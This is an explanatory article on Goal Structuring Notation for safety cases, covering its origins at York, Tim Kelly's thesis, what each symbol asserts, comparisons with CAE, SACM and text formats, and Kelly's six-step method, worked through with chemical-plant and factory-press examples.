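# Goal Structuring Notation and Kelly's "Arguing Safety" Method for Safety Cases

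## What a safety case is and where goal structuring notation came from

Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an argument as a diagram. Engineers use it mostly for safety cases, in which the developer or operator of a dangerous system tries to show that it is safe enough to use. Researchers at the University of York began work on GSN in the early 1990s. Tim Kelly, then a doctoral student there, defined what its symbols mean and set out a method for using them in his thesis *Arguing Safety* (1998). Engineers have since used GSN for fighter aircraft, railway signalling, air traffic control, medical devices and the driverless pods at Heathrow's Terminal 5.

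### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The broader term "assurance case" covers arguments of the same form about other properties, such as security. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) explains that his own definition includes the word "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the developer has to show that the remaining risk is below a level agreed to be tolerable. The developer also has to state the use and the environment, since almost anything, even a house brick (Kelly's example), is dangerous in the wrong place.

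A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm. For example, wheels locking under braking is a hazard, and a crash that results is an accident. A large part of many safety cases is a list of hazards, with reasons to think the design has removed each one or made it rare enough. What counts as "rare enough" depends on the industry and on how bad the outcome would be. In a teaching example in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011) allows a catastrophic hazard a probability of one in a million per year. British regulators often also ask that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", which obliges the developer to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is out of all proportion to the gain.

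Evidence means the results of tests, analyses, simulations and inspections, and records of the system in service. By 2003 Kelly had reviewed a number of industrial safety cases, and he complained that they often contained plenty of evidence but very little explanation of it. A safety case might include hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of failures that could produce a hazard) without explaining which safety objective they supported. He adds that a document called the Safety Case is not a safety case if it contains no compelling argument.

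### From rules to arguments

Under the older, prescriptive approach to safety regulation, the regulator or a professional body wrote down how to build a pressure vessel or lay out a plant, and the operator claimed safety by complying. This approach has advantages because inspectors can check compliance and the rules preserve the lessons of past accidents. But a rule gives the conclusion of someone else's safety argument without the reasoning, so when a design is new, neither the regulator nor the operator can easily tell whether that reasoning still applies. In a 2011 lecture, Kelly said that developers know more about their products than regulators do, which makes it odd for regulators to have to work out what would make those products safe.

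Under the alternative, which regulators call goal-based, the authority sets the objective and the developer or operator must produce an argument that the system meets it. Compliance with standards becomes one of the claims in that argument.

Britain moved in this direction over several decades, in large part because of accidents. The nuclear industry was writing safety cases in the 1950s, the decade of the Windscale reactor fire. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them and that regulation should set goals. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974, the same year an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people. The Piper Alpha oil platform fire, which killed 167 people, and the Clapham Junction rail crash both happened in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended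 safety cases for offshore installations, regulations of 1992 required them, and railway regulations followed in 1994. In Kelly's reading of Piper Alpha and Clapham, designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically, though neither industry was ignorant of safety or short of standards.

### The trouble with prose

By the mid-1990s, many British engineers had to argue that their systems were safe, but they had little guidance on what a good argument looked like. In their 1995 conference paper *Safety Case Development*, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid described problems they had seen in the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries.

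They begin by dividing a safety case into a high-level argument and its supporting evidence. Their example is a system with two lanes, meaning two parallel channels either of which can do the job. The high-level argument is that two lanes are enough to meet the safety requirements so long as they fail independently. The supporting evidence consists of calculations showing that the hardware's failure rates are acceptable and an analysis of common-mode failures, which are single causes that would disable both lanes at once. Suppose each lane fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both lanes fail together once in a million demands. If one shared power supply can disable both, the figure could be close to one in a thousand, even though the hardware calculations for the separate lanes would be the same. Without the argument, a reader could not tell that the system's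 safety depends on the common-mode analysis.

In the safety cases that Wilson and colleagues studied, readers had to reconstruct this kind of link for themselves. The typical case was one long linear document that summarised other documents. Only painstaking human review could keep its cross-references consistent, and the volume of low-level analysis obscured the main argument. The three researchers always had to annotate a case to extract its structure, though a convincing argument often emerged when they did.

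Some of the faults went beyond presentation. Only a few individuals knew key assumptions, which were never written down. Teams ran several kinds of safety analysis on the same system without checking them against one another, and Wilson and colleagues report "surprising inconsistencies" between the results. Calculations appeared without their formulae, so when an input changed, somebody had to guess how the original analyst had got the answer. Companies that built similar systems repeated much of the same material from case to case with no organised way of reusing it.

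Many teams also wrote the safety case only after finishing the design. Kelly's 2003 paper illustrates the problems this can cause with British Nuclear Fuels' Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield. The designers reached a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department, which found hazards serious enough to rule out a convincing safety case. The designers then redesigned the plant, again leaving safety until afterwards, and ran into other serious problems. Only the third redesign, which took the safety case into account from the start, produced a plant that they could argue was safe.

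To show how prose can obscure a safety argument, Kelly reproduces a passage from a real safety case with the system's identity removed. The passage is about warnings that appear when no equipment has failed. It carries forward assumptions from a section of one document, refers to hazard 17 in a section of another, and states that test operation will need operating limits while somebody gathers more data on the extent of the problem. It is hard to tell from this whether anybody has controlled the hazard. Kelly accepts that prose can work, and he prints a second passage that clearly states a requirement, explains how the design meets it and points to the evidence. But he argues that not every engineer writes this clearly, and that people reading the same ambiguous text may each understand the argument differently.

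These observations come from experienced people, not a survey. The 1995 paper says outright that it does not consider most safety cases flawed. It reports from experience that the skill of safety engineers usually produced sound cases, "if not obviously compelling" ones. Its concerns were the cost of writing, checking and updating safety cases, and the errors introduced during maintenance.

### Toulmin and the ASAM projects

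York first tried a remedy from philosophy. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin had proposed a layout for everyday reasoning that formal logic handled badly. The claim is what the speaker wants accepted, and the grounds are the particular facts offered for it. The warrant is the general rule that justifies the step from grounds to claim, and the backing is the support for that rule. For the two-lane system, the claim is that the system meets its failure target, and the grounds are the measured failure rates and the common-mode analysis. The warrant is that two independent channels will rarely fail together, and the backing is probability theory and experience with redundant hardware.

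The publicly funded ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager) project tried to apply Toulmin's layout directly to industrial safety cases. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, written for a national assessment of research, records early findings that the layout didn't suit industrial users, who needed to present their reasoning at several levels of abstraction. Toulmin's layout describes a single step of reasoning, but a safety case contains hundreds of steps that build on each other. A project director may want to see the three or four claims that the case rests on, while an assessor wants to follow one of them down to the failure rate of a particular valve.

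Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do, already had a way to do this. In methods such as KAOS, developed by Axel van Lamsweerde and his colleagues, the engineer repeatedly breaks a broad goal into subgoals until each is small enough for one person or component to take responsibility for it. York combined this hierarchy with Toulmin's ideas. A goal corresponds to Toulmin's claim, a strategy roughly to his warrant, and a justification to his backing, while a solution points to the grounds. The hierarchy adds the ability to place any goal under another, so readers can stop at whatever depth suits them.

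The work continued in a second project, ASAM-II, with Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace, Lloyd's Register, Logica and York Software Engineering as partners. Early industrial use was limited to trials and pilot projects at those firms. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, also built on Toulmin, developing a second graphical notation called Claims Argument Evidence over the same decade.

### The notation in 1995

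Wilson and colleagues give the fullest early example, for an experimental computer-aided braking system in a car. Their top goal is "Provide Safe Computer Aided Braking System". Below it they place design principles, including one that no single point of failure should lead to a hazard. The design has three braking algorithms of increasing sophistication, from pedal-proportional braking to anti-lock control of each wheel, and a monitor that uses the most sophisticated result available.

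The authors then looked for hazards by taking each of the eleven data flows in the design and asking what would happen if it went wrong in any of six ways, for example if a value came late, or never came, or was wrong without anyone being able to detect it. That makes 66 questions. The exercise turned up seven hazards, among them a complete loss of braking and a braking response out of proportion to what the driver asked for. For the disproportionate response they drew a fault tree and reduced it to the minimal combinations of events that would cause it. In logical notation, the result comes to:

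W₁ ∨ W₂ ∨ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ B)

W₁ and W₂ mean that the first or the second advanced algorithm delivers a wrong value which gets through. N₁ and N₂ mean that the same algorithms deliver nothing. B is any one of four faults affecting the basic algorithm, such as a failed sensor or corrupted memory. The first two terms each contain a single event, which the design principle had ruled out. The example therefore adds goals requiring both advanced algorithms to "fail silent", that is, to output nothing rather than a wrong value. The car then depends on the basic algorithm as its last resort, so that algorithm must have high integrity, and the proposal is to run it in triplicate. A safety argument written after the design was finished could have recorded the weakness, but too late to change the design cheaply. The example is meant to illustrate the method, and its authors warn against treating it as a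 real analysis of braking systems.

Several elements of this notation did not survive into the core of GSN as engineers now use it:

- A *model* was a symbol for a description of the system, such as a plant schematic or a functional diagram, over which a goal was expressed. Subgoals inherited their parent's models unless the author said otherwise.
- A *constraint* limited the ways in which an engineer could satisfy a goal, and it applied all the way down. In the braking example the constraints were the motor industry's software guidelines and the company's quality procedures.
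- A *choice* recorded that there had been alternative strategies and why the designers picked one.
- *Criteria* gave the measures for deciding whether a goal had been met.

Goals also belonged to a named stakeholder, such as the customer or the regulator. These features make the 1995 notation look like a record of the whole design process, from which a reader could extract the safety argument. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded rationale would exceed what certification needs, and their prototype software could select a subset for the regulator.

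The wording of goals also supports this. "Provide Safe Computer Aided Braking System" is an instruction, which cannot be true or false. In later GSN a goal is a claim, written as a proposition, and the reader has to decide whether to believe it. The change took a few years. Kelly and McDermid's April 1998 paper *Safety Case Patterns* already has a symbol for context, which replaced the model as the way to tie a claim to a particular description of the system, but it still has a symbol for the stakeholder.

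### What Kelly's thesis added

Kelly joined York as a research student in 1994. According to the university, the early papers established the idea of goal structuring but did not definitively define the notation. Firms such as Rolls-Royce tried it with promising but inconsistent results, since two engineers could use the same symbol to mean different things.

The thesis addressed this first by defining each element and the connections allowed between elements. It then gave a six-step, top-down procedure for building a goal structure, which the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) still reproduces with Kelly's permission. York says the method became an essential part of GSN training, which is probably a large part of why this thesis, rather than the earlier papers, became the standard citation.

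The other two contributions concern reusing and maintaining arguments. Argument patterns are reusable arguments with gaps to fill in for a particular system. Kelly and John McDermid, then professor of software engineering at York, first published on them in 1997, borrowing the idea from software design patterns. Maintenance means keeping a safety case accurate while the system is in use. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid observe that changing regulations, new evidence and design changes can challenge a safety case, and that many engineers were struggling to keep up. The links in a goal structure help because an engineer can start from the element affected by a change and trace which claims depend on it.

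Sources give different dates for Kelly's thesis. He completed it in September 1998, but some sources give 1999 because it is York report YCST 99/05, as listed on the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Library* page. The Version 3 standard and the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) both print 1988, which is a misprint, as Kelly arrived at York six years after that. The subtitle also varies, appearing as "Managing Safety Cases", "Safety Case Management" and "Safety Case Development".

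### The standard and its users

For more than a decade, the thesis and York's courses were the closest GSN had to an official definition. In 2007, users from industry and universities began work on a common definition. Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* came out on 16 November 2011 and lists sixteen contributing organisations, including BAE Systems, Thales, Adelard and the Ministry of Defence. Version 2, released in January 2018, made clarifications and minor corrections. Version 3, released in May 2021, is a larger revision. It develops the notation for modular arguments and adds ways to attach a separate argument about confidence and to show challenges to a claim.

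Version 3 of the standard appears to be current as of October 2026. The Safety Critical Systems Club, which hosts the standard, mentions no successor on its *Goal Structuring Notation* page. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) provides a machine-readable version of the notation, and its January 2026 revision still uses Version 3 as its source.

It is harder to tell how widely engineers use GSN. York's submission to the research assessment, which rewards universities for showing that their work has had an effect, reports that 75% of all UK military aircraft have a safety case based on GSN. The figure comes from Adelard, which sells a software tool for drawing such arguments. Both York and Adelard had a reason to favour a high figure, and neither says how Adelard counted. The submission also reports that the tool had 3,000 licensed users worldwide, most of whom used it for GSN. These figures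 date from about 2013.

The evidence that serious projects adopted the notation is firmer. Kelly's 2003 list includes the Eurofighter's avionics, the Jubilee Line extension of the London Underground and the control systems of Rolls-Royce Trent engines. The *Annex A to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) explains GSN to readers of the safety case for the RAF's Tornado aircraft, which uses the notation in its other annexes. According to York, Eurocontrol's manual for European air traffic management requires GSN arguments in safety case reports, and the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 cites Kelly's thesis.

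It is unclear whether any of this has made systems safer. Kelly reports that companies using GSN found the arguments easier to understand and agreed on them sooner, but he gives no measurements. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed research on safety cases in general and judged the evidence for their value to be poor. Much of it consists of interviews, literature reviews and reports from individual large projects, which they describe as "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three work at York, so the criticism comes from within the same school. They also think the lack of evidence is partly excusable, since few safety cases are public and no company is likely to pay to assure the same system twice just to compare the results.

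## What each symbol in the notation asserts

Engineers now take the meaning of each symbol from Version 3 of the standard, in which the Assurance Case Working Group describes six kinds of element and two kinds of link, and specifies which elements may be connected. The example here is again the two-lane system, now used for the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, where either lane can close a valve when the pressure gets too high.

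### Elements and links

| Element | Shape | What it presents | Required wording | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | One proposition, with a subject and a verb | Each lane fails on at most one demand in a thousand |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning between a goal and the goals supporting it | A brief description of the approach | Argument from the failure rates of independent lanes |
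| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | A noun phrase | Lane test report |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Information that fixes the scope of a claim or strategy | A noun phrase for a reference, a sentence for an explanation | A demand is a pressure reading above the trip limit |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement taken as true without support | A full sentence | Both lanes are in service at every demand |
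| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a claim or strategy | A full sentence | The site licence sets the limit of one failure in a million |

The rules for wording each element follow from its purpose. "Lane reliability" cannot be a goal because it is only a topic. A solution, such as a test report, makes no claim, so the author has to state in the goal above it what the report is supposed to show.

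A goal can follow these rules and still be too vague to be worth arguing for. The UK Ministry of Defence guidance *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* calls "System X is acceptably safe" a less powerful claim than one that also names the system's operating concept. The author then has to attach a context showing where to find that concept.

GSN has two types of link. SupportedBy, drawn as a line with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. InContextOf, drawn with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. Core GSN permits no other connections, so an author who wants to link a strategy to a solution must put a goal between them. SupportedBy arrows point from a claim to its support, opposite to the direction of the reasoning.

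A hollow diamond at the bottom of a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has deliberately left that line of argument unfinished. An assumption, by contrast, is a statement the author asks the reader to accept without support. The Ministry of Defence advises projects to draw the diagram early, while some claims still rest on assumptions, and to replace those assumptions with evidence as testing and analysis produce it.

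The standard also forbids loops. A goal may have several parents, so a goal structure is not always a tree, but no goal may support itself, directly or through other goals, or supply its own context. Suppose the plant's engineers argue that their monitor catches every lane fault because the fault log contains none that it missed, and that the log is complete because the monitor catches every fault. These claims support each other, but no evidence supports them. The ban is a drawback for systems that contain feedback, and some existing diagrams may violate it, since *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) lists cycles among the things that anyone checking GSN arguments has to handle, along with drawing conventions that vary between organisations.

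### The conditional behind a diagram

When an author draws arrows from goal G1 to goals G2 and G3, the standard gives the drawing an exact meaning. The author asserts that if G2 and G3 are true, this is sufficient to establish that G1 is true. Any assumption joins the premises. With one assumption, A1, the assertion is

(G₂ ∧ G₃ ∧ A₁) → G₁

where ∧ means "and" and → means "if the left side is true, so is the right". At the bottom of the diagram, an arrow from a goal to a solution asserts that the cited evidence is sufficient to establish the goal. Context settles what the words in the formula mean. Strategies and justifications drop out of it altogether. They help the reader follow the argument, but an author could delete them all, reconnect the goals, and still be asserting the same conditional.

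For the shutdown system, let the four elements be:

- G1: The shutdown system fails on at most one demand in a million.
- G2: Each lane fails on at most one demand in a thousand.
- G3: The lanes fail independently of each other.
- A1: Both lanes are in service at every demand.

The step from the premises to G1 multiplies one in a thousand by one in a thousand. Three things might go wrong at the plant, and each tests this step in a different way.

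| Situation | G2 | G3 | A1 | G1 | What has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lanes share a power supply, which fails on one demand in two thousand | True | False | True | False | A premise |
| Operators repair one lane for a few days each year while the plant keeps running | True | True | False | False | The assumption |
| The switch that passes the lanes' commands to the valve jams on one demand in ten thousand | True | True | True | False | The conditional itself |

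The author's conditional still holds in the first two situations, because it only covers cases where every premise is true. The jammed switch refutes it, because every premise is true and the system still fails about a hundred times as often as allowed. To repair the argument, the author must add a goal, G4, that limits how often the switch fails. If that limit is one failure in ten million demands, the lanes and the switch together could still fail 1.1 times in a million, so the author must also tighten G2. Limiting each lane to one failure in 1,100 demands would reduce the total to about 0.93 in a million.

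Under the standard, the conditional also means that a goal with two strategies under it needs both, so neither is a backup for the other. Suppose the plant's engineers add a second strategy under G1, based on ten years of service at similar plants. If a reviewer rejects the service record, the argument as drawn no longer supports G1, even if the failure rates alone would have been enough. The same rule applies to two solutions under one goal. The standard has a symbol for choosing between alternatives, but it is meant for reusable argument patterns, and the author normally has to make the choice before delivering the argument.

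Contexts and assumptions apply to everything below the element they are attached to. If a context on G1 defines a demand as a pressure reading above the trip limit, the tests that support G2 must count demands the same way. Counting manual shutdowns as well would undermine the argument, and the standard does not allow it. A justification applies only to its own element, so an author who needs it elsewhere must state it or link it again.

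A context can be a full sentence, so an author can use one to slip in a claim without evidence. For example, "The lanes share no components" is most of the argument for G3, although it sounds like background information.

The standard warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and that the reader has to decide whether the evidence supports the top goal. It reads an arrow as "sufficient to establish", but that sufficiency is the author's assertion, and the author may be wrong. Nothing in the syntax would have exposed the missing switch, and an author could cite an irrelevant document as the solution for G2 without breaking a rule on how to connect or word the elements. The Ministry of Defence warns that a poorly applied diagram can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour". It adds that reviewers find it harder to notice what an argument omits than to check what it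 contains, so they could overlook the missing switch.

### Deductive and inductive steps

A step is deductive if true premises guarantee its conclusion, and inductive if they only make it likely. With a goal for the switch added, the shutdown argument is close to deductive, because only arithmetic remains. Many steps in a safety case are inductive. For example, a thousand successful tests make a low failure rate likely, and controlling every hazard on a list makes a system safe only if the list is complete.

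"Sufficient to establish" need not require deduction, because engineers also use "establish" for something weaker. Holloway's *Safety Case Notations*, a 2008 working paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, lays out a safety argument like a proof in school geometry but deliberately replaces "prove" with "establish". Holloway explains that safety arguments are rarely if ever deductive, so their conclusions hold only to some level of confidence.

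John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wants to keep closer to logic. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) accepts that no assurance case amounts to proof and describes assurance cases as inductive. But he uses deduction as the benchmark, because logic supplies a clear test for deductive arguments and there is no satisfactory, agreed way to assess inductive ones. He also regrets Toulmin's influence, because he thinks Toulmin's approach gives up the main advantage of logic, which is that it separates reasoning from subject matter. Anyone who accepts "A implies B" and accepts A has to accept B, even if they know nothing about chemical plants. In his later lectures, *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) says that a compelling argument must be "indefeasible", a philosophical term meaning that no further fact would overturn the justification.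 The first version of the shutdown argument fails this test, because learning about the switch overturns it.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than a choice between proof and guesswork, but it affects what an author has to write. On the deductive reading, the diagram has to include every hidden premise, even those that nobody can prove. One of the standard's examples is an argument from the elimination of all hazards, with the assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified". Writing this down moves the doubt out of the reasoning and into a statement that a reviewer can see and question, though the doubt remains.

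On the inductive reading, the author may leave a gap between premises and conclusion, but should tell the reader how large it is. Small gaps add up, so if a top claim depends on a chain of ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of holding given that the steps below it hold, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%.

Authors can strengthen an inductive step with what Rushby calls confidence claims. He finds them in DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. One section deals with whether the software's high-level requirements correctly represent the requirements of the wider system. Two subclaims would cover this: the software requirements capture the system requirements completely and correctly, and they add nothing extraneous. DO-178C has objectives for both, and it lists five more, including that the requirements be verifiable. Verifiable requirements can still be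 wrong, but engineers can check them more reliably, which gives the reader more reason to trust the checks behind the two main subclaims. Authors can now use GSN's assurance claim point to keep this kind of support separate from the main argument.

Rushby also notes that some claims make sense only if another claim is true. For example, "x/y is greater than 3" means nothing if y is zero. If each subclaim assumed that all its neighbours were true, two claims could each depend on the other, which is the circularity the ban on loops is meant to prevent. He therefore proposes letting a subclaim rely only on those that come before it in the same step. Six years before Version 3, he also complained that GSN did not clearly define assumptions, justifications and especially contexts. Version 3 does specify how much of the argument each one applies to, but it leaves authors and reviewers to make sure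 that nothing lower in the argument contradicts them.

The person drawing the diagram has good reason to try the deductive reading first, even if the finished argument will not be deductively valid. Asking whether all the premises could be true and the conclusion false takes little effort and reveals the switch.

### The same argument in CAE and SACM

Claims Argument Evidence (CAE), Adelard's notation, has fewer kinds of element than GSN. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe three in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*: claims, evidence, and arguments linking the evidence to the claim. Their definition of evidence includes established facts, assumptions and lower-level claims, so in CAE G1 is the top claim and G2, G3 and A1 are all evidence for it. The argument would explain why the failure rates can be multiplied and why the engineers believe the lanes are independent. Rushby observes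 that this text can be quite long in CAE, which puts more stress on justifying each step, whereas a GSN diagram conveys the argument mainly through its structure. CAE arrows point from the support up to the claim, the opposite direction to GSN's.

Bishop and colleagues classify arguments by type. Multiplying failure rates is a probabilistic argument. A formal proof that the control software meets its specification would be deterministic, and an appeal to the skills of the staff would be qualitative. Other things being equal, they prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones and probabilistic to qualitative.

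CAE's guidance might have helped with the switch. It provides standard building blocks for single steps of an argument, such as dividing a claim by component or by operating mode, and gives the conditions under which each division is valid. For example, dividing a system's failures by component is valid only if the list of components is complete. GSN's reusable patterns cover larger parts of an argument, which Rushby thinks makes it harder to state when they hold.

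The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is mainly for software tools. A metamodel defines the kinds of element and relation that a program can use to build a model, and the Object Management Group, an industry standards body, issued this one so that different tools could exchange assurance cases. *Model based system assurance using the structured assurance case metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes what SACM adds to GSN. In GSN, the solution under G2 is a circle containing the words "lane test report", whereas SACM lets the author link the claim to the report itself. The author can also define "demand" once, in a controlled vocabulary, and refer to that definition wherever the word occurs. If the claims are in a formal language, a program could redo the multiplication when a new test changed one of the failure rates. The author could also record an objection about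 the switch as a counter-argument. Wei and colleagues said GSN had no specific means of doing this, but version 3 of the GSN standard added one in 2021.

Wei and colleagues encourage engineers to use SACM, but they were among its main contributors and also originated GSN. They concede that SACM's complexity and the lack of guidance make it hard to adopt. They also cite a survey that found 32 tools supporting GSN. Several of the tools that store arguments as models use their own definition of GSN, so one tool may not be able to read another's files. Those that claimed to support SACM mostly supported the first version, which a substantially different second version had replaced in 2018. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) instead starts from the premise that safety case practice can improve substantially without additional notations or tools.

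### Writing the argument as text

Holloway had a more basic complaint. He finds diagrams like GSN's hard to use, and suspects that other people who prefer words to pictures do too. Lawyers and philosophers, he points out, have always written their arguments mostly in prose. His paper takes one GSN argument, about a control system with three hazards and two protection systems, and rewrites it in five ways:

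- *Normal prose* sets the argument out in ordinary paragraphs.
- *Structured prose* keeps the paragraphs but labels each claim, strategy and piece of evidence.
- An *outline* numbers and indents short statements, much like the text inside GSN's boxes.
- A *proof layout* has two columns, with statements on the left and the reason for each on the right.
- A *LISP style*, named after the programming language, nests the elements in brackets, so that a context applies to everything inside its brackets.

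Two of Holloway's versions contain slips. In the normal prose, he writes that all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", where the outline correctly has "eliminated", and a reader could easily miss the error. In the last line of the proof layout, he concludes that all three hazards are under control but cites only the lines about the second and third. Somebody checking line by line would notice the omission. This is one man's working paper, and a similar slip could occur inside a GSN box, but it suggests that text can be checkable if its layout requires the author to list the premises of each step.

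Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, later developed two formats more fully: a table and a short monograph. The monograph states the main conclusion, lists the supporting conclusions from the top down, argues for them from the bottom up, and ends with a glossary. They want the writer to state each assumption only once, at the highest level where it applies, because repetition can make an assessor more confident than the argument justifies. Drawing on psychological studies of reading, they recommend the fully explicit monograph for assessors who are new to a field. The table may suit experts better, since filling in unstated steps makes them think. They do not say which format is superior.

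Holloway predicted in 2008 that text would become the main way of writing safety cases, with diagrams in a supporting role. The interviews reported in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) show little sign of this. Of 19 practitioners, 17 had used structured notations such as GSN and 13 had used narrative reports. Six had used only structured notations, and two had used only narrative reports. The Ministry of Defence tells its projects that a safety case without either GSN or claim trees is not necessarily inferior.

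### Whether diagrams help readers

The standard repeats Kelly's view that GSN makes arguments easier to understand, as do Wei and colleagues, again without measurements. Many of the practitioners interviewed in 2024 said that structured notation helped them and their colleagues organise information. Four were critical, and one of them complained that details of syntax and semantics distract from the essentials of the argument. These are opinions about usefulness, and engineers can find a notation helpful without understanding an argument any better.

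NASA published two contractor reports on whether assurance cases work. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) examined twelve uses of assurance cases from various fields and reviewed methods for evaluating them. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) examined their effectiveness. According to Habli and colleagues, the second report extracts seven claims, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, improve the allocation of responsibility and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues value the list but consider its claims too coarse to study easily, and the results rest entirely on the kind of literature reviews and interviews they found inadequate. None of the seven is a direct claim that systems with assurance cases have fewer accidents. The claim closest to notation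 is that assurance cases organise information more effectively than conventional methods. But evidence for that claim would not show that the diagrams were responsible, because an assurance case can also be written in prose.

To isolate the effect of the diagrams, researchers would have to give readers the same argument in GSN and in text and compare how they do. Holloway thought in 2008 that nobody had done this, and no such controlled experiment appears to have been published since. The closest study, Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), tested whether the notation influences how writers structure an argument, not whether readers can follow it.

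Researchers have run experiments on other kinds of engineering diagram, and their results don't all point the same way:

- Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, gave one group threat models with graphical notes on risk and another group the same models with textual notes. The two groups understood them equally well, but those with the graphical notes spent 23% less time per task on average.
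- Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that in experiments with master's students, tables were better than icon-based diagrams for understanding security risks.
- Staron, Burden and Heldal tested 87 students in Italy and Sweden on software requirements. Those whose documents included requirement diagrams understood the requirements better and took no longer.

The students in the last experiment had diagrams in addition to text, so the experiment supports using both but gives little evidence about replacing one with the other. All three experiments concern documents about risks or requirements, and following a chain of claims down to its evidence may be a different skill.

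They also measure comprehension, but a safety assessor most needs to notice when an argument is wrong. Holloway asks which is worse, an argument that fails to convince people of something true or one that convinces them of something false. If diagrams made every argument easier to accept, including the bad ones, readers could score well on comprehension while assessors approved more dangerous systems. A more useful experiment would give half the assessors a GSN version of the shutdown argument and the other half a text version, both with the switch left out, and count how many in each group asked what connects the lanes to the valve.

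## How Kelly's six-step method builds an argument

The rules of GSN govern the finished diagram and not the thinking behind it. Kelly's six-step method is a procedure for that thinking. It starts from the claim the author most wants to establish and works down to the evidence:

1. Identify the goals that the argument has to support.
2. State the basis of each goal, meaning the information a reader needs in order to judge it.
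3. Identify a strategy for supporting the goal.
4. State the basis of the strategy.
5. Elaborate the strategy by writing the new goals it calls for, then return to step 1 with each of them.
6. Identify solutions for any goal that evidence can support directly.

The method is recursive. After step 5, the author returns to step 1 and treats each new goal in the same way as the top one. A branch ends when its lowest goal is specific enough for a test report, an analysis or an inspection to support it without further explanation. Some branches need more levels than others, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group tells authors not to aim for any particular number of levels.

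### The method applied to a factory press

The Working Group illustrates the method with a fictional automated press at the CCC Whatford Plant. The argument is only partly developed, but one branch runs from the top goal to an inspection report.

In step 1, the author writes the top goal, "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant". A common mistake is to start with a claim that belongs lower in the argument, such as "Interlocks fitted to machinery" (an interlock stops a machine when, for example, somebody opens a guard). That claim may be true and easy to prove, but a reader who starts there won't learn which risk the interlocks reduce or whether they reduce it enough.

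Next, the author looks in the goal for terms that a reader might misunderstand. Three contexts, "Press Design", "Press Operation" and "CCC Whatford Plant", point to the documents that explain them. Without the "Press Operation" context, a reader who assumed that "operate" includes oiling the machine and clearing jams could approve an argument that considers only normal production.

The author deliberately leaves "acceptably safe" undefined, because the Working Group regards the whole supporting argument as its definition. The drawback is that if the argument deals with three hazards, "acceptably safe" means only that those three are controlled. Where a regulator has set a limit on tolerable risk, citing it here would give the reader a firmer standard to judge the argument against.

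In step 3, the author asks what would convince a reader that the goal is true. The author can divide the claim, for example by arguing that a system is safe because each of its subsystems is safe. This would repeat the mistake over the shutdown switch if a hazard came from the way the subsystems connect. The author can also restate the claim in terms closer to the design. A requirement for "defence in depth" might become a claim that three independent protection systems can shut the plant down.

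The safety argument for the press uses two strategies, "Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards" and "Argument of compliance with all applicable safety standards & regulations". In GSN, when two strategies sit under one goal, both are needed to support it, so a breach of one regulation would undermine the top goal even if the engineers had controlled every hazard.

Authors often misuse strategies by hiding claims in them. A strategy worded "Interlocks used" describes the design when it should describe the reasoning, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the interlocks work. Core GSN does not let an author attach evidence to a strategy, so that claim would go unsupported and probably unnoticed. The Working Group would reword the strategy as "Argument by appeal to the use of interlocks" and put any claim about how well the interlocks work in a goal.

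The Working Group compares a strategy to the note that a mathematician writes between two lines of working. In its example, the note is "divide both sides by y", which leads from

3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y

to

3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17

The note lets a reader check the step. It also shows, perhaps by accident, why a strategy needs its own basis. Dividing by y is valid only if y is not zero, which the example does not mention. If y is zero, the original equation holds for every value of x, but the shorter one holds only when x is 3.4. In a safety argument, the author would record "y is not zero" as an assumption in step 4.

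In the press example, step 4 adds two contexts, "All identified operating hazards" and "All applicable safety standards & regulations". These repeat the wording of the strategies, so they help only if they refer to actual lists, such as the numbered entries in a hazard log. If the author left "all identified operating hazards" undefined, they could address three hazards or thirty and claim to have covered them all, and a reviewer would have no list to check the claim against. The claim that the list is complete needs an assumption or an argument of its own, and the unfinished example has neither.

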